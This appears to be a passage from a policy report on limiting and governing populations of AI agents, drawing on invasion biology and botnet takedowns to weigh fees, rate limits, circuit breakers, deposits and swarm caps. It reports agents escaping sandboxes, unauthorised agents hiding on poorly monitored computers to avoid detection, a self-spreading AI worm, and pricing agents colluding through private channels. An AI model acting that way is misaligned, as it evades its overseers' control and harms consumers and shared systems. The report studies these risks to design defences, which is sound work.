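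In 1999, biologists found black-striped mussels in a marina in Darwin, Australia, probably within six months of their arrival. The authorities closed off the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and nearly a decade later nobody had seen the mussel there again. The poison also killed other animals in the bay, so the authorities accepted certain damage to avoid damage that was larger but uncertain. A cloud company would face a similar choice if it had to shut down a whole data centre to stop a few unauthorised agents, because the shutdown would also cut off innocent customers.

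### Lessons for AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka, like Geist and colleagues, have applied models from ecology to AI. *Agents in a Tangled Bank*, a law article, argues that agents operate within ecosystems of other agents, people and institutions, so regulating agents one at a time is not enough. It draws on environmental law and on how the law already treats people, companies and animals. Past species invasions offer more practical lessons, though these have not been tested on agents.

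#### Control the routes of entry

Ballast rules make ships treat their water before releasing it, regardless of what lives in it, so nobody has to predict which species will become invasive. From 1959 to 2006, people discovered a new alien species in the Great Lakes every seven months on average. Roy and colleagues report that the number of newly established species fell by 85% after Canada and the United States introduced ballast rules in 2006 and 2008, almost two decades after the zebra mussel arrived. That would mean about one new species every four years.

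An agent would need computers, accounts or money to keep running without permission. A hosting company could limit how much computing power any new customer can rent in its first week, without working out whether the customer is a person, a firm or an escaped agent. One careless company could undermine the others' efforts, just as weak border checks in one country put its neighbours at risk of invasive species.

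#### Count before identifying

Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population without finding every animal. Suppose a scan of a network finds 200 unknown agents. A second, independent scan finds 150, including 30 that the first scan also found. The first scan therefore found a fifth of the agents in the second. If it also found a fifth of all the unknown agents on the network, there are about 1,000 of them.

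Estimating the number of agents from two scans requires recognising agents that appear in both, perhaps by the machines they run on, but it doesn't require knowing who owns them. A registry would help find the owners later. If some agents hide better than others, the estimate will be too low, because both scans will tend to find those that hide poorly.

#### Act while numbers are small

*Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) lists several conditions for eradication, one of which is that people must remove animals faster than the population grows, at every population density. Suppose a group of unauthorised agents grows by 30% a week, and a security team can remove 200 a week. The team can keep up only if there are fewer than about 667 agents, because 30% of 667 is 200. A group of 50 would pass that number in about ten weeks if left alone. After that, the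 same team would fall further behind every week.

The words "at every population density" matter because the last few animals are often the hardest to find. If the team found only 20% of the agents each week once few were left, the number of agents would grow again by about 4% a week (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). The team would have to keep working indefinitely, which Bomford and O'Brien describe as the alternative to eradication.

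#### Expect a delay before harm

An alien species can be scarce and apparently harmless for decades. The amethyst gem clam lived in small numbers in the western United States for over 50 years. Then the European shore crab, another alien species, reduced the numbers of a competing native clam, and the gem clam became extremely abundant. No one could have predicted this increase by studying the gem clam alone.

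Something similar could happen to agents if their surroundings changed. Thousands of forgotten shopping agents might do nothing for a year because they couldn't pay for anything, then start buying when a shop began accepting a form of payment they could use. The delays would probably be shorter than in nature. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages in May 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. Even so, a few months without incident after a release are weak evidence that a population of agents is safe.

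### Where the comparison breaks down

Most agents depend on owners who pay for their computing. Unlike a mussel, which gets its food free from the water, an agent stops when nobody pays, unless it can earn or steal what it needs. Many ordinary agents that people lose track of will therefore disappear without anyone hunting for them. The dangerous agents are the ones that can support themselves, and AI Frontiers, a newsletter, warns that AIs with no person behind them might run on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection.

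People can also switch off some agents remotely, which they cannot do with zebra mussels. A company that serves a model only from its own data centres could take just minutes to stop every agent that uses it. But this option is missing where it would be most useful, because the agents best placed to spread by themselves run on open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

Agents also change when developers update them. The best warning that a species will cause trouble is often its record elsewhere, so officials keep lists of prohibited species. A list of dangerous agents could be out of date within weeks, because an update can give a whole population a new ability overnight. An update can also remove a fault from every agent at once, which isn't possible with an invasive species.

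Eradication is the wrong goal for AI agents because people want most of them. People often disagree even about whether to eradicate a species. In *A Systems Perspective*, Rickowski, Ruland and colleagues (2025) give the example of rainbow trout, which people have released into many rivers and lakes for anglers, although the trout harm native animals. They recommend mapping how people and species depend on one another before deciding what to do. Removing an agent that many small businesses relied on could similarly do more damage than leaving it in place.

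The most serious difference from invasive species is that agents can do harm without reproducing or spreading. Fifteen restaurant assistants can book every table in town, and two pricing agents can overcharge drivers, without any increase in their numbers. In these cases every agent is where its owner put it, so there is nothing to intercept at a border and no small early population to remove. Invasion biology is therefore useful against unauthorised growth, one of the dangers in this report, but of little help with congestion or collusion.

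### Botnet clean-ups

Botnets are a closer precedent for unauthorised growth than mussels. A botnet is a group of computers that someone has taken over with malicious software and can control remotely. Like runaway agents, the software copies itself onto other people's machines and uses their computing power.

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft patched the weakness it used. Each day, infected computers looked for instructions at 250 web addresses that the worm calculated from the date. Security companies and internet authorities worked out the addresses and registered them first. The infected computers then contacted the defenders instead of the worm's makers, so the defenders could count them without knowing who owned them. A later version used up to 50,000 addresses a day, and the defenders had to persuade registries around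 the world to help.

They cut the worm's makers off from the infected computers but did not remove the worm. Cleaning each computer was up to its owner, and nearly a million were still infected six years later. With no one to give them orders, those computers did little harm. Agents in the same position might be more dangerous, because they can choose their own steps without waiting for instructions.

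In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious programs. They used the servers to send infected computers an update that deleted Emotet that April. By November, it was spreading again. Veitch and Clout list preventing a new invasion among the standard conditions for eradicating a species, and the police had not met that condition.

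The Mirai malware spread in 2016 through cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords. It was easy to remove but hard to keep out. Restarting a device erased it, but another infected device could find the same password and install it again within minutes. One of its makers also published the code, which other people used to build new botnets. Open-weight models create the same difficulty because anyone who has the weights can use them to build new agents.

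Boudry's suggestion that tame AIs could hunt feral ones has a precedent too. In 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. It searched for new computers so aggressively that its traffic slowed many networks. Biologists have had better results with natural enemies, partly because they now test these species before releasing them. According to Roy and colleagues, introducing natural enemies has worked in more than 60% of documented cases against alien plants and invertebrates, although the introduced species can also attack others.

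The operations against Conficker and Emotet depended on finding the addresses or servers from which the software received commands. The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues tested would have been harder to stop this way, because it ran its model on the machines it had taken over. Defenders would have had to fix the vulnerabilities it exploited, one machine at a time.

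## Limits on the population rather than on each agent

The defenders against Conficker and Emotet acted after the software had spread. Companies and governments can also set limits in advance on how many agents run, which agents can reach one another and which kinds of behaviour are rewarded. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the need for such limits with the example of a hundred fishing boats. After a radio warning about whales, 90 captains go home without a catch, while ten ignore the warning and return with a full one. Making the 90 captains more careful wouldn't protect the whales, but a fine worth more than a day's catch would give the other ten a reason to turn back.

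### Fees and rate limits

A fee on use reduces contention for shared resources. In the commons model described earlier, user i takes x_i units and each unit is worth a − X, where X is everyone's total use. If each unit also costs t, the user's return becomes

x_i(a − X) − t·x_i = x_i(a − t − X).

This is the old formula with a − t in place of a, so N selfish users now take N(a − t)/(N + 1) in total. The best total is a/2. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

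t = a(N − 1)/(2N).

The fee equals the harm that one more unit does to the other users. Each additional unit lowers the value of every unit by 1, and at the best level of use the other users hold a(N − 1)/(2N) units, so the fee per unit is a(N − 1)/(2N). A single user pays nothing, because it slows nobody else down, while ten users each pay 0.45a per unit. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

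With ten users, the fee raises the total return from 33% of the maximum to 100%, but the users keep only 10% and the collector gets the rest. The users are worse off than before unless the collector gives the money back. If the collector divides it equally among them, the correct fee rises to 0.5a, because each user gets back a tenth of what it pays.

Nobody has a reliable count of agents, but the fee can be set without a precise one. If the collector assumes ten users and there are a hundred, the total return is still 99% of the maximum. Overestimating *a* is much worse. A collector who thinks *a* is twice its true value would charge 0.9*a*, which would reduce use so much that the return would be only 33% of the maximum, the same as with no fee.

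Anyone who runs a website, cloud service or marketplace can charge such fees. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee for adding text to a database that agents share, which would be low for new, verifiable information and high for text that mostly repeats what is already there. They also suggest very small taxes on dealings between agents, though they warn that these have drawbacks. In Anthropic's queue experiment, where agents made 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs, a fee of a hundredth of a cent per request would have come to about $2 per job, but would have been negligible for an agent that made only one request.

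A rate limit also discourages repeated requests, and it doesn't require payments. But a limit on each agent doesn't limit the total number of requests if the number of agents keeps growing. The case for fees and limits is based mainly on theory and human experience. Reid and colleagues cite research showing that people can sustain a shared resource if they monitor its use, enforce quotas and punish repeated violations more severely.

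### Sealed markets and circuit breakers

Sealing off a market of agents keeps a failure among them from reaching everyone else. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a partial seal, in which agents get outside information only through approved gateways, and a person checks payments, programs and messages before they leave the market. They also consider a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

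Having people check every action quickly becomes impractical. If a thousand agents each take 217 actions a day, the average in IDC's forecast, and a person can check one action a minute for eight hours, the market needs about 450 checkers. They could check only large payments, but many small ones could still cause trouble.

Past attempts to seal agents in are also discouraging. By September 9, 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) had counted three major incidents in which agents escaped the software sandboxes meant to contain them. A public market connected to thousands of shops and banks would probably be harder to seal than a test environment.

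Circuit breakers stop a cascade by slowing or pausing activity when it becomes unusual. The best evidence for them comes from finance, where a five-second pause helped end the fall in futures prices during the flash crash of May 2010. Tomašev and colleagues would start with higher fees or rate limits for the busiest agents, and pause all non-essential activity only if that failed.

Delays can serve the same purpose. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier. The rush leads that supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next one. A compulsory one-day delay would give people time to react, but the agents would still arrive together a day later. Giving each agent a random delay of up to 30 days would turn 9,000 simultaneous switches into about 300 a day.

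A marketplace operator can pause trading on its own marketplace, but no operator alone can stop a cascade that runs through several. Reid and colleagues note that operators have no forum for joint action, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone's business.

Restarting may also be difficult. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents that kept avoiding a service after it recovered. They started using it again after learning that one of them had succeeded. An operator that lifts a limit may therefore have to show agents that the service works.

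### Required diversity of models

Agents that run on different models are less likely to make the same mistake at once. A marketplace or a regulator could therefore limit the share of agents that run on any one model.

Diversity can also hinder collusion. Keppo and colleagues suggest that their language-model and Q-learning sellers never settled on high prices because neither could interpret the other's signals. But two sizes of the same model still colluded, so a rule that counted versions of one model as different models might do little to prevent collusion.

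Agents running on the same model can sometimes act differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* also discusses earlier experiments on congestion. Giving every agent the same warning kept their choices aligned, and the congestion continued. Giving each agent a private random number brought one group's losses close to those of agents choosing independently, but it did little for Chong and colleagues' agents, perhaps because those agents were competing while the other group shared a goal.

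### Reputation and deposits

Reputation systems discourage cheating by letting agents avoid others with bad records. A marketplace can run such a system, but the records are of little use unless the marketplace knows who owns each agent. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. A hundred good reviews might therefore come from one or two owners. Language models that summarise other agents' reports also tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues knew of no working reputation system that had solved both problems.

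A marketplace can discourage misconduct without relying on reviews by requiring a deposit for each agent, which is forfeited if the agent is caught. If cheating earns $100 and the marketplace catches 5% of cheats, the deposit has to exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A firm with a thousand agents would have to set aside more than $2 million. The deposit would discourage firms from running very large numbers of agents, but it would also exclude many small firms.

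Deposits have some experimental support. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites one study in which deposits reduced collusion among agents and another in which monitoring combined with limits on messages reduced it. In a third, an instruction not to collude was unreliable, but an enforced rule worked. All three studies tested these measures while collusion was forming, so the same measures might do less against an established cartel.

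### Caps on swarm size

A cap on the number of coordinating agents could keep a group from reaching the size at which it grows by itself, or from pooling enough ability to do serious damage. Developers and cloud companies can impose caps on their own systems, and population pacing is a gradual version of such a cap. Reid and colleagues also recommend limits on computing resources and total spending. Those limits would also cover a few very fast agents that do as much as a large group of slow ones.

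Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms. Davenport reasons that agents need a human watching them, and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. Such a limit would greatly slow some work. Ten agents would need about ten years to work as many hours as OpenAI's agents spent on the fluid-flow problem.

A limit of ten would also miss many harms, such as price-fixing by two agents or a fight among three. Fifteen restaurant assistants with 15 different owners would not count as a swarm. The cap seems better suited to incidents like the one in July 2026, but OpenAI had meant those agents to work separately. A useful law would have to count agents that could coordinate, as well as those whose owner meant them to.

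### Four layers and three settings

Tomašev and colleagues expect every one of these measures to fail sometimes, so they combine them in four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Change what agents gain and whom they can reach | Fees, partial seals, circuit breakers, deposits |
| Agent safety | Admit only agents that meet a minimum standard | Resistance to malicious prompts, a reliable way to stop an agent |
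| Monitoring | Notice new kinds of failure | Live measures of risk, independent human overseers |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, taxes on excessive computing power |

If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of failures, only one failure in 10,000 gets past all of them. But several layers depend on knowing who owns each agent. If errors in the ownership records make all four layers miss the same 1% of failures, about a hundred times as many failures get through.

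Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let agents charge more, and insurance that costs more for risky agents. Their framework is designed for a large future network of agents, and they acknowledge that many of its parts don't exist yet.

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework focuses on who can act. A company that runs every agent in a system can impose any limits it chooses. In a marketplace that several companies share, the members' agreement can require limits and joint tests, and the marketplace's software can enforce them. Voluntary restraint is unlikely to last there, because less careful rivals will take whatever the careful ones leave. On the open internet, a company can do little more than restrict its own agents and treat all others as untrustworthy.

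A company may also be in a riskier setting than it thinks. If it builds a help desk for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, its system includes an agent it doesn't control. The framework doesn't analyse dealings between two consumers' personal agents, although products such as Muse could make these common.

### Safeguards that conflict

Letting agents communicate can prevent overload but also help them fix prices. Conversation reduced overfishing in the GovSim experiments, and Anthropic suggested a forum for agents that were flooding a queue. But Anthropic's pricing agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers that could message one another asked for more than the competitive price throughout, while sellers that couldn't stopped doing so after ten rounds. The sellers with messages made less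 profit than those without over the full 30 rounds, though their high prices began to pay off towards the end.

A marketplace could allow messages only on certain subjects. For example, agents in a queue might use a form with fields for their place in line and expected finishing time, but none for remarks about prices. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed forms partly because they give agents fewer ways to collude openly. Fixed forms can't prevent all collusion, since sellers can also learn from public prices.

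Diversity involves a similar conflict. It makes agents less likely to fail in the same way, but Johnson found that mixing models made overload worse when a resource had room for less than about half the agents. Johnson points out that a developer can know the ratio of capacity to agents before releasing any. But the ratio can change later. With five charging points for seven electric cars, the ratio is above one half, but four more cars would bring it below. A diversity rule that had helped could then start to do harm without any change to the cars' software.

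Johnson also found that overload fell when agents facing scarcity formed groups, so a ban on swarms could prevent this benefit. The experiments were too small for regulators to treat one half as an established threshold.

### Agents with different owners

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) asks who decides the terms on which different people's agents deal with one another. An owner authorises an agent to make deals, but nobody authorises the usual prices and standard conditions that emerge from thousands of deals. Baronchelli judges any arrangement by whether a person harmed by those prices or conditions can reach someone with the authority to correct them.

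Some people with weaker agents won't know they got worse deals. In a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with a stronger model as the seller's agent and $38 with a weaker one. Yet people with weaker agents rated their deals almost as fair as everyone else rated theirs.

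A single regulator could halt a cascade across several marketplaces and give every victim one place to complain. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured such central machinery, whether people or a group of agents, could disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Governments also show little interest in creating a single regulator. The trade publication Forkast reports that in September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new AI regulators and favour existing rules for each industry.

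Baronchelli thinks a few separate platforms are more likely. Each would control its own agents tightly, but nobody could settle disputes between platforms. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that agents controlled by dominant companies would increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. It calls for agents that users control, open standards and rules to protect competition. Platforms may also have little reason to stop some harms. For example, a platform that takes 5% of every sale could earn more when sellers collude to raise prices.

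The United States has moved towards letting AI companies govern themselves. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed on September 29. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can punish violations.

Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among institutions, as markets already do. A stock exchange can pause trading, a regulator can investigate and a court can award damages. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a version for agents, with separate bodies to make rules, carry out tasks and judge the results. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose own digital token is part of the design. The paper illustrates the idea with a hypothetical case rather than an experiment.

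Suppose pricing agents from two platforms overcharge a driver for petrol. Each platform could reply that its agent broke no rules. A single regulator with the right powers could order both platforms to change. If powers were divided, a competition authority could investigate and a court could order compensation, but this might take years and would require a law that covers tacit collusion.

Powers divided among several institutions are better suited to compensation than to emergencies. The flash crash was largely over in about half an hour, which is too little time for several institutions to agree on a response. Each market would need one body that could pause trading by itself, and other bodies could review its decision afterwards.

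### The case for waiting

One objection to all these limits is that they are premature. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with a few agents, and a badly chosen fee can waste as much as having no fee. Existing laws may also be adequate, as the G20 principles assume. Reid and colleagues reply that shared systems for identity, monitoring and emergency stops are cheaper to build while the market is forming, and may be impossible to add once agents operate in large numbers.

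Most recent proposals in the United States would limit something other than the number of agents. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow a company to run 10,000 modestly capable agents. An opinion article in Common Dreams supports the aim but also urges Congress to restrict what agents may do, however intelligent they are.

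Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, partly because of the July 2026 incident. Slower progress would give researchers more time to test population limits. It would also help those limits last, because each more capable model can lower the number of agents needed for unauthorised growth.

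The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on September 3, comes closer to addressing whole populations of agents. Forkast reports that it would set standards for lists of agents and tamper-proof logs, which would be compulsory for federal contractors and voluntary for other companies. The standards would help officials count agents and decide whether stronger measures were necessary, but would not limit the number of agents.

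Some measures prevent much more work than others. A fee charged only at busy times prevents little work when there is room for everyone, and a circuit breaker does nothing until something unusual happens. But a ban on groups of more than ten agents would stop useful projects every day, including those that posed no danger.
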